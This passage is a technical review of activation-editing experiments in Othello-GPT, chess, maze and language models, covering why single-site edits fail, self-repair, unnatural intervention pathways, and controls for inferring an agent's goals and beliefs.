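Attention in layers 5 to 8 could copy the old colour from token positions the experimenter did not edit. If so, the edit should work once the experimenter also changes those positions or blocks attention to them. The single-site edit should also fail more often in long games, which have more unedited positions. In a convolutional network, which has no token positions, unedited channels can have the same effect.

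The edited vector could also still contain the old colour, which is one of the two explanations Nanda and colleagues proposed for why they had to edit several layers. An edit after layer 4 acts on the sum of everything the first four layers wrote, so a strong enough edit removes old information along the edited direction. But old information along another direction, such as the one for discs that have just flipped, remains however strong the edit is, and the experimenter would have to replace the whole vector to remove it.

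Nanda and colleagues' other explanation was self-repair. To detect it, the experimenter has to compare two runs of the same game. If there is self-repair, layer 5 pushes the disc further towards white in the edited run than in the unedited one.

The network might also compute its moves by a route that doesn't use the edited representation. Probes at every later layer would then show a black disc while the network kept predicting the old moves, and repeating the edit at more layers would not help. In Othello-GPT, edits at every layer still worked late in the game, which counts against a separate route strong enough to preserve the old moves.

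Finally, the edit may have had the wrong direction or size. In that case, a different vector or strength should work at the same site, without edits anywhere else.

| Explanation | Probe readings in later layers | What should make the edit work |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited positions supply the old fact | Usually drift back to white | Changing every position at that layer, or blocking attention to the unedited ones |
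| Old information remains in the edited vector | May show black or a mixture | Replacing the whole vector |
| Later components react | Drift back to white | Removing the extra push that the edit provokes |
| Another route bypasses the edit | Stay black | Editing the other route too |
| Wrong direction or size | May show black, even though the network uses a different direction | Changing the vector or its strength |

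Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a component that turns the disc white again could get the real colour from the unedited positions.

### The complete-cut argument

In an appendix to their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues explain the failures by the unedited positions. They treat a network as two functions in sequence. The function f₁ turns the input x into an intermediate representation Z, and f₂ turns Z into the output:

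output = f₂(f₁(x))

For the output to depend only on a set of activations Z, every path from the input to the output must pass through Z. In a transformer, this means Z must include the activations at every token position in one layer.

The original Othello edits changed only the last position, which Li and colleagues describe as an engineering choice. They argue that old information from the other positions still reaches later layers, so an edit at one layer has some effect but works less well than edits at several. They cite the original results for the effect of a single-layer edit, but those results appear to include only one such run, at layer 8, so little data supports this part of the argument.

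Li and colleagues' definition uses a cut across all token positions at one layer, whereas the repeated edit changes vectors at one position across several layers. They reconcile the two by treating each layer as a separate cut, with an intermediate representation Z₄ at layer 4, Z₅ at layer 5, and so on. The repeated edit changes part of each representation from Z₄ onward, which they call an ensemble of interventions. Each edit is incomplete, but all of them encode the same changed fact. Li and colleagues add that the benefit of repeating the edit fits the probe results, which found the board at every layer.

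One explanation is that the residual stream works like scratch paper. Several layers write parts of the board to it, and several layers read from it, either to fill in more of the board or to predict a move. An experimenter can therefore read the board at one layer but may have to change it at several to control the output.

Repeating the edit may help because of the order of operations within a layer. In layer 5, attention adds information from earlier positions, the MLP processes the result, and then the experimenter edits the stream again. Old information can therefore influence only one MLP before the next edit counteracts it, whereas after a single edit at layer 4 it can accumulate through four layers.

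A useful cut has to come after the network has computed the board and before it has finished using it. Every series of edits that runs to layer 8 includes a complete cut, because only the last position matters after the final layer, but by then the network has finished using the board.

Li and colleagues also conjecture that a better technique could have a strong effect by editing all positions at a single layer. Two experiments come close to this. Karvonen's single-layer chess deletions covered every position, and the rotation in *MetaOthello* probably did too. Both worked well at the right layer, but neither was an edit to one disc in Othello.

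An edit of that kind would be hard to design. Suppose White played E6 on move 10, and the experimenter wants the disc to be black after move 20. E6 is empty at the first nine positions. From position 10 onwards, the experimenter would have to write "black" at every position, alternating between the "mine" and "yours" directions. But a black disc on E6 could have changed which discs flipped later and which of the recorded moves were legal. The vectors would also still contain the information that White played E6, and later layers could use it to recompute the real colour.

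### Editing one position in a language model

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports two experiments on language models that test how much the unedited positions matter. A single edit failed almost completely in one experiment and usually worked in the other.

To study the failure, researchers gave two models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They also made a second version of each prompt, with the answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the inputs. They then ran each model on the shuffled prompt and replaced the vector at the last token position with the one from the correct prompt, leaving the examples shuffled.

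Replacing the vector at one layer, about a quarter of the way through the network, hardly changed the models' preference for the right answer. With the vector replaced at that layer and every later one, the models preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The single-layer replacement had 1.4% of the effect of this repeated replacement in one model and −1.5% in the other.

The single replacement copied a complete vector from a real run, so nothing of the old vector remained at that site. The new vector also had the size and direction that the network produces when it does the task correctly. The unedited positions, with their shuffled examples, are therefore the most obvious explanation for the failure, although later components may also have reacted to the edit. It is also possible that the network had not yet brought information about the task to the last position by that layer, so the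 copied vector contained little of use.

The success of the repeated replacement does not show how many middle-layer replacements the network would have needed. The series ends by replacing the last position after the final layer, which alone determines the output, so the output must match that of the correct prompt.

In the other experiment, Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed this bit in the main model's layer 12 activations at one written token and left the text unchanged. When computing the next state, the model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

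This edit left the model enough information to recover the real state, since the prompt still contained every move and the written token still showed the old bit. Presumably the model didn't recover it because it had learned in training to take the current state from the latest written token. Under the first set of rules, blocking one attention link from that token at layer 22 removed 94% of the edit's effect.

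An incomplete cut allows the old fact to return, but whether it does depends on what the later layers take from the unedited positions. Othello-GPT never outputs its board, so it must recompute the board at each new position from earlier moves and partly computed boards. This makes it more exposed to old information than the models in this experiment.

### The Hydra effect

Most of what researchers know about self-repair comes from language models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt and measured how the other layers changed.

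The method compares a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of an answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect also includes the changes the layer causes in later layers. If removing a layer only damaged the network, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct one. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, because later layers partly made up for the loss.

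McGrath and colleagues found two kinds of compensation. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, which they named the Hydra effect. When they removed layer 18, for example, layer 20 took over part of its work. They also found that late MLPs normally lower the score of the leading answer, and lower it less once an earlier layer has stopped supporting that answer. The 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite is the combined effect of both kinds in the middle layers. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause.

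The two kinds of compensation can look the same from outside. Suppose an early component adds x to a score and a later one adds f, so that the score is

y = x + f

If f = −x, the later component always cancels the early one, so the score is zero whether or not the early one is there. If f is normally zero but equals the missing amount when x is gone, the score stays at its full value. Removing the early component has no total effect in either case, but only in the second does another component replace its contribution.

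Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right word, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many heads, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from word to word. For some words, the score rose after the head was removed.

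Part of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length before the model computes its scores. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything that remains slightly larger. Suppose an answer has a score of 15, and removing a head that adds 0.5 shortens the stream enough to scale everything else up by 2%. The score becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation could compensate for around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warned that the figure was rough.

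Another part came from components that were already offsetting the head's effect before it was removed. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In one model, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined, though which neuron did so varied by prompt.

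Rushing and Nanda also discussed a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, each layer reduces the error remaining in the stream's current estimate of the answer, so later layers would correct a damaged estimate without any special backup. Nanda and colleagues had described Othello-GPT in similar terms, because its representation of the board and its predicted moves both improve from layer to layer. If the hypothesis holds for Othello-GPT, later layers should correct an edited disc as if it were an error. But Rushing and Nanda also listed evidence against the hypothesis, including some basic kinds of attention head that don't seem to undergo repair.

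### Repair as a fixed response

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) questions whether components react to damage at all. It argues that much of what looks like self-repair is a response that was already there before the edit. Removing a component tests only one value of it, so the test can't distinguish a backup that switches on from a second component whose output always depends on the first. Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the edit to tell the two apart.

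They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a series of values, described by a dose λ. At λ = 1 the neurons keep their normal values, at λ = −1 they take the values they would have on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit supported the model's answer. If a backup switches on when the signal disappears, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most contributions followed a straight line:

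contribution = b + γλ

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of them the slope was negative, so the unit supported the answer more as the main neurons supported it less. One such unit in Google's Gemma model normally contributed −2.1, working against the answer, but its contribution rose to +3.9 over the full range of doses. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range.

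The responses followed a straight line only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and levelled off beyond that. If a correcting response in a game network levelled off too, it could cancel most of a moderate edit but not most of a very strong one. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task and chose units linked to words for true and false, so the 52 to 16 split doesn't describe the models as a whole.

Their results also make normalisation look less important. It explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, compared with roughly 30% in Rushing and Nanda. The difference may come from the type of edit, since giving a neuron the opposite value doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream the way removing a head does. Changing a disc from white to black is more like the neuron edit.

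### No direct measurement in a game network

No one appears to have published a direct measurement of self-repair in an Othello or chess network, and the maze and Sokoban experiments didn't include one. The language-model results don't substitute for such a measurement, because they concern the scores of answers. McGrath and colleagues left open whether later layers also restore facts inside the network, as they would have to for an edited disc to change back.

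In the closest observation so far, the C4 disc turned white again one layer after Li and colleagues edited it. But their probe readings don't show how strongly layer 6 would have shifted the disc towards white without the edit.

That comparison would be simple to make. Let w be the probe's direction for "white" on C4, converted to "mine" or "yours" for the player to move, and let u be the total that a layer adds to the residual stream. For each layer after the edit, the experimenter would calculate

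r = w · (u in the edited run − u in the unedited run)

If r is zero, the layer added as much towards white as it does without the edit. If r is positive, the edit caused it to add more. A large positive r at layer 6 would be direct evidence of self-repair.

### A toy example

In this invented example, a network stores a square's colour as a single value, positive for white and negative for black. The value is +4 after layer 4, and the experimenter wants it below zero after layer 8.

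In the passive version, layers 5 to 8 each add 1, whatever the current value is, and without an edit the value ends at 8. To make the final value negative, the edits must subtract more than 8 in total, whether there is one edit at layer 4 or five edits, one after each layer from 4 to 8. Five edits can therefore succeed where a single edit fails only if they subtract more in total than the single edit does.

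In the active version, each later layer halves the gap between the current value and +4. Without an edit, there is no gap and the value stays at 4. If the experimenter subtracts E after layer 4, the four remaining layers reduce the change to E/16. The final value is 4 − E/16, which is negative only if E is more than 64.

Now suppose the experimenter subtracts a smaller amount e after each of the five layers. The first edit goes through four halvings, the next through three, and the last through none. Together they lower the final value by

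e × (1/16 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.9375e

This has to be more than 4, so e must be more than about 2.06, for a total of 10.3 over all five edits. Spreading the edit out reduces the required total to about a sixth.

| | Passive: each layer adds 1 | Active: each layer halves the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total needed, one edit at layer 4 | More than 8 | More than 64 |
| Total needed, five equal edits | More than 8 | More than about 10.3 |
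| Final value after one edit of 12 | −4 | 3.25 |
| Final value after five edits of 2.4 | −4 | −0.65 |
| What layer 5 adds after one edit of 12 | 1 | 6 |

"Active" here means only that the amount a layer adds depends on the edited value. The active version does not need a backup that detects damage. For example, if v is the current value, a layer that halves the gap between v and 4 adds 2 − v/2. It follows this rule in every run and adds nothing when v is 4. Ahmad and colleagues found this kind of fixed response in language models.

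### Telling passive dilution from active correction

The toy example suggests holding the total edit strength constant and changing only how many layers share it. With a total of 12, one edit and five edits give the same result in the passive version, but only the five edits succeed in the active version. The existing Othello and chess comparisons didn't hold the total constant, so either version could explain an advantage from editing several layers.

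In a real network, the test is harder to interpret because the layers use the value before it reaches its final state. When the passive version gets five edits of 2.4, the value is still positive after the edits at layers 4 and 5 and becomes negative only at layer 6. A network that had begun to compute moves by then would be using the old colour. Spreading the edit therefore has a disadvantage, and if five edits still beat one edit of the same total, that would be good evidence of active correction. If they did no better, the network might still be correcting edits, because the delay in turning the value negative could hide the benefit of spreading them.

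Measuring what each later layer adds avoids this problem. The experimenter would also vary the size of the edit, as Ahmad and colleagues did. If layer 5 adds the same amount whatever the size of the edit, its contribution is passive. If the amount grows in proportion to the edit, the layer has a fixed correcting response. A backup that switches on would respond only to larger edits.

Removing the extra push would show whether it makes the edit fail. Rushing and Nanda separated sources of repair by holding later components at their normal outputs. In a board network, that would also stop the later layers from computing new moves, so the experimenter should hold only the part of each layer's output that lies along the disc's direction and let the rest respond. In the active version, an edit of just over 4 would then be enough, instead of more than 64. In the passive version, an edit would still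 have to exceed 8.

In another test that would transfer easily, Shih and colleagues added a steering vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early removed its effect on the answer, so the model had not yet turned the vector into a lasting change. In the toy network, an experimenter could subtract 12 after layer 4 and add it back after layer 6. The passive version would end at its normal value of 8, but the active version would end at 6.25, above its normal value of 4, because layers 5 and 6 would have undone most of the edit before the experimenter reversed it.

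The strength an edit needs is weak evidence by itself, because passive dilution, active correction or a poorly aligned direction could each explain why only an oversized edit works. The steering vectors that worked in the language models of Shih and colleagues were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts. At the natural length they had almost no effect. In *MoRFI* (2026), the best steering vectors for a language model were only 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as the shift they were meant to reverse. The paper attributes the excess to setting the scale on a different dataset. It adds that the results are consistent with self-repair, which it didn't measure.

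If later layers correct the disc, the experimenter still has to find out where the real colour comes from. Blocking attention from the last position to the earlier ones after layer 4 would test whether it comes from those unedited positions. If it does, the correction should disappear. Otherwise, the colour must still have been somewhere in the edited vector, and replacing that whole vector should stop the correction. Blocking attention may also damage the predictions for other reasons, so the experimenter would need to apply the same block in an unedited run and check that the network still predicts legal moves.

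## What a failed or successful edit says about an agent's goals and beliefs

A mouse that walks to the top-right corner of a maze may be after the cheese there or the corner itself, and we can't tell which from its route alone. Researchers would like to find out by editing the network's representation of the cheese's location, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing where the mouse goes next. In this kind of test, a belief is a representation of a fact that the network uses in later computation, and a goal is the outcome that the agent's choices tend to bring about.

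The result of an edit is evidence about an agent's goals and beliefs only if the edit changed the intended belief and affected the output only through that belief. An edit at one site may leave the belief unchanged because the network stores other copies of it. If many sites are edited together, the edit may succeed by changing the output directly rather than through the belief.

### Three cases and two outcomes

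Suppose the cheese is in the top-right corner, and the experimenter edits the network so that it should represent the cheese at the top left.

| Did the edit take hold? | What the mouse pursues | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The cheese, as supposed | Top left |
| Yes | The corner | Top right |
| No | The cheese or the corner | Top right |

If the experimenter changes the cheese's location in one channel but ten others still place it in the top right, a mouse that wants only cheese may keep walking there, just as a mouse that wants the corner would. A probe on the edited channel won't reveal that the edit was incomplete, because that channel does hold the new location.

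Starting with the real cheese at the bottom right would distinguish the cases better. A cheese-seeking mouse should go there if the edit fails and to the top left if it succeeds, while a corner-seeking mouse should go to the top right either way. The maze agent pursues both targets, so the experimenter also needs to compare the edit with placing real cheese at the edited location. The edits of Mini and colleagues steered the mouse less effectively than real cheese did, so at least some of their failures aren't evidence about the mouse's goals.

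Editing a network's beliefs would be most useful for situations that experimenters can't stage. In those situations, they can't check an edit by comparing its effect with that of actually moving the cheese. They could instead test the editing method on a fact that matters whatever the goal is. For example, moving a wall in the network's representation should change the routes to both the cheese and the corner if both pass that wall. A method that works for walls could still fail for cheese, whose position may be encoded in more places.

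### Is channel 55 a motive or a belief?

Mini and colleagues describe the cheese-tracking channels as goal representations, and their edits as using the network's "internal motivational API". In the discussion under their original report, a reader suggested that channel 55 might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Moving the cheese changes that belief but not the agent's desire for cheese, so a channel that follows the cheese looks more like a belief.

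In one reply, the researchers said that the channels don't all feed a single, general-purpose record of the cheese's location. Because the channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under different conditions, each could be a perceptual trigger for a separate part of the agent's cheese-seeking behavior.

Another reply defined the motivation more broadly, as whatever computation in the network draws the agent towards a target that moves with the cheese when there is cheese. Under this definition, Channel 55 is part of the motivation, so the motivation changes when an edit changes where the agent "thinks" the cheese is. The researcher added that any motivation must eventually break down into operations that don't look like motivation.

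The reader accepted that last point but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, the experimenter can't easily tell which false belief would make it carry out an instruction such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Editing other parts of the agent, which the reader would call its values, might give such control. The researchers agreed about the limits of editing beliefs and said they were mainly interested in how motivations are built.

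This dispute is partly about how to define motivation. Under the broad definition, any representation that helps draw the mouse to the cheese is part of its motivation, and no experiment could show otherwise. The narrower question, whether channel 55 marks "cheese is here" or "go here", can be tested, but only with an agent that sometimes has a reason to avoid cheese. An experimenter could train a network to seek cheese in mazes with a green border and avoid it in mazes with a red border, find a channel that tracks the cheese in both, and move that channel's peak to a new square. If the channel encodes a belief about where the cheese is, the agent should approach the new square in green-bordered mazes and avoid it in red-bordered ones. If it encodes an attraction, the agent should approach the square in both.

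The existing agent doesn't use the cheese's location for a second purpose when choosing moves, so both readings predict mostly the same behaviour. It also outputs a running estimate of future reward, which its training method uses. If moving the peak in channel 55 closer to the mouse raised this estimate as much as moving the real cheese does, that would favour the belief reading. This would be weaker evidence than that from the red and green mazes, because an attraction signal could also affect the estimate.

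The mouse sometimes ignores an edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese. This gives some support to the belief reading, since we would expect the same behavior if later layers received the new location and then applied their usual conditions for pursuing cheese. However, the mouse would also ignore the location if the edit had failed.

### Pushing the output directly

The opposite mistake is to credit an edit with changing a belief when it has only changed the answer. In Othello-GPT, leaving aside normalisation, the score of a move m is

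score(m) = u(m) · h

where h is the residual stream after the last layer and u(m) is the row for that move in the final linear map. If the experimenter adds αw at each of k layers and no later layer responds, the score changes by

kα (u(m) · w)

If the board direction w overlaps with u(m), the edit makes move m more likely even if no layer uses the altered board. The main Othello results are open to this objection because Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues both kept editing through the last layer.

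Other results make it unlikely that a direct push explains most of the effect. Single edits at the end of the network did little in the Othello networks of Hazineh and colleagues and in Karvonen's small chess network, even though no other edits had a more direct path to the output. Edits in the middle layers worked much better. But pushes at many layers can together have a larger effect than a single late push, so the cleanest check is to repeat the coordinated edit while leaving the last few layers unedited.

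In a maze, the mouse's route helps distinguish an edit that changes its target from one that directly pushes it "up". A direct push would drive the mouse into walls whenever the way to an upper target begins with a step down or sideways. If the mouse follows the corridors to the edited location, later layers must have combined that location with information about the walls.

### Edits through an unused pathway

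An edit can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to calculate by hand. It has three hidden values and copies its input x to its output y:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The value h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on y, while h₂ could affect y but is zero for every input. If we run the network on x = 1 and copy in the activations from a run on x = 5, but only along the diagonal direction between h₁ and h₂, the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. A successful edit of h₃ would give the same output, yet h₃ still holds its old value. The output changed because the variation in h₁ made h₂ nonzero.

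Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in the language model GPT-2. In their task, a sentence mentions Mary and John and says that John gave something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until copying activations along it produces the wanted output. The direction was supposed to encode which name came first. The table shows how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

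| Site in layer 8 | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part | Everything at the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the component that can't affect the next step by itself, like h₁ in the small network. For the residual stream, the researchers counted only three attention heads known to matter for this task as the next step. Inside the MLP, the edit depended heavily on the disconnected part, and copying the entire MLP activation had no useful effect. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend editing the residual stream, which all information at a token position has to pass through, and using more than the final output to check the result.

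Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃, the direction that carries the signal. Part of h₃ lies in the space that has no effect on the output, because a change in h₃ can cancel a change in h₂. Without that part, the edit from 1 to 5 gives only 1.8, so the test rejects the correct direction as well as the wrong one. They also consider the MLP edit a failure to find anything, because it made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases. In a further experiment on factual recall, the direction came from a single pair of facts, so it might not work for any others.

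The reply shows that removing the disconnected part isn't enough to settle the question. It does less to explain why one direction in the MLP had an effect when the whole MLP activation had none. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, but they think this is unlikely, especially since random weights give the same result. Both groups agree that the name information is mainly in the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' own search reached about 70% accuracy, compared with 4% in the MLP.

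Li, Nanda, Karvonen and their colleagues made all their Othello and chess edits in the residual stream, and the maze edits were made after a residual addition. These edits therefore avoid the problem of changing an MLP that the main signal bypasses, but later layers may still have responded abnormally.

### Later tests of unnatural edits

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of edit produced activations unlike those in ordinary runs. Even copying values from real runs can do this. If the normal activations fill a circle of radius r, combining the x-coordinate of its rightmost point with the y-coordinate of its topmost point gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that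 ordinary runs don't use. Such a pathway is good enough for steering the mouse, but inferring the mouse's goal requires an edit that works through the usual one.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often edits mislead by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Distance from normal activations was a poor warning sign. On a pronoun task, misleading successes were farther from the nearest normal activation than sound ones only 21% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

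Liu and Chen did better with a test further along the network. They reran each edit while forcing later neurons to stay within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. This measure ranked the misleading successes higher 82% to 100% of the time if the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on such out-of-range activity. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, when the search had to avoid the directions known to matter. The problem therefore seems rare for ordinary edits and more common when a search must find a direction that works. An Othello network would suit this test well, since researchers can generate enough ordinary games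 to establish the normal ranges.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose copying the whole state as a yardstick. To a first approximation, the effects of separate parts add up to the effect of the whole:

effect of the whole = effect of the edited direction + effect of the rest

In one small language model, a direction learned with distributed alignment search (DAS) moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Copying everything except that direction must then move the answer back about twice as far as replacing the input moved it forward. Across fourteen models, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess measured just before the output by training the search to match the natural effect instead of rewarding it for larger effects. A bigger change in the output is therefore not better evidence that an edit has isolated a belief.

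In the board-game studies, researchers found the probe directions by training on activations, with no reward for changing moves. But they often chose the edit strength α by how well it changed the moves, which could again make the edits somewhat too effective. For any altered board that legal play can reach, an experimenter could test for this by finding a game of equal length that ends on that board, copying in its activations at every position after one layer, and comparing the resulting move scores with those from the edit. In the maze, moving the real cheese already provides such a comparison. The edits had less effect than this on average, so there is no sign that they were generally too effective.

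### Controls for edits at several sites

Most of the controls that a coordinated edit needs appear somewhere in the board-game and maze studies, though spread over different experiments.

| Control | What it helps rule out | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance of that size would do the same | Davis and colleagues (chess); Bush and colleagues (Sokoban); Mini and colleagues (cheese vector) |
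| Edits to irrelevant squares | Any board edit would do the same | Li and colleagues' saliency maps; Baldwin's edit to A1 |
| No edits in the final layers | A direct push on the output | Middle-layer edits by Hazineh and colleagues, Baldwin and Karvonen |
| Facts that should not change | Damage to the rest of the representation | Error counts in Othello; Karvonen's readings of other pawns |

When an edit spans several layers, the random control should use a vector of the same length as the edit's at each layer. Comparison with random directions can also show that a direction found by a probe is unimportant. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), removing two, four or eight dimensions from which a probe could decode distance hardly affected the network's predictions, while removing the same number of random dimensions lowered accuracy substantially.

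Editing an irrelevant square is a stricter comparison than using a random vector, because it uses the same kind of direction as the real edit. Baldwin's network failed this check when changing A1 also changed B2. The Othello error count automatically covers part of the last control, but the chess legal-move rate does not.

An edit that tests an agent's goals should leave unchanged all the other facts the agent needs to reach its target. After an edit to the cheese's location, for example, the mouse should still treat every wall as a wall. If it starts walking into walls, its failure to reach the new location isn't evidence that it had a different goal.
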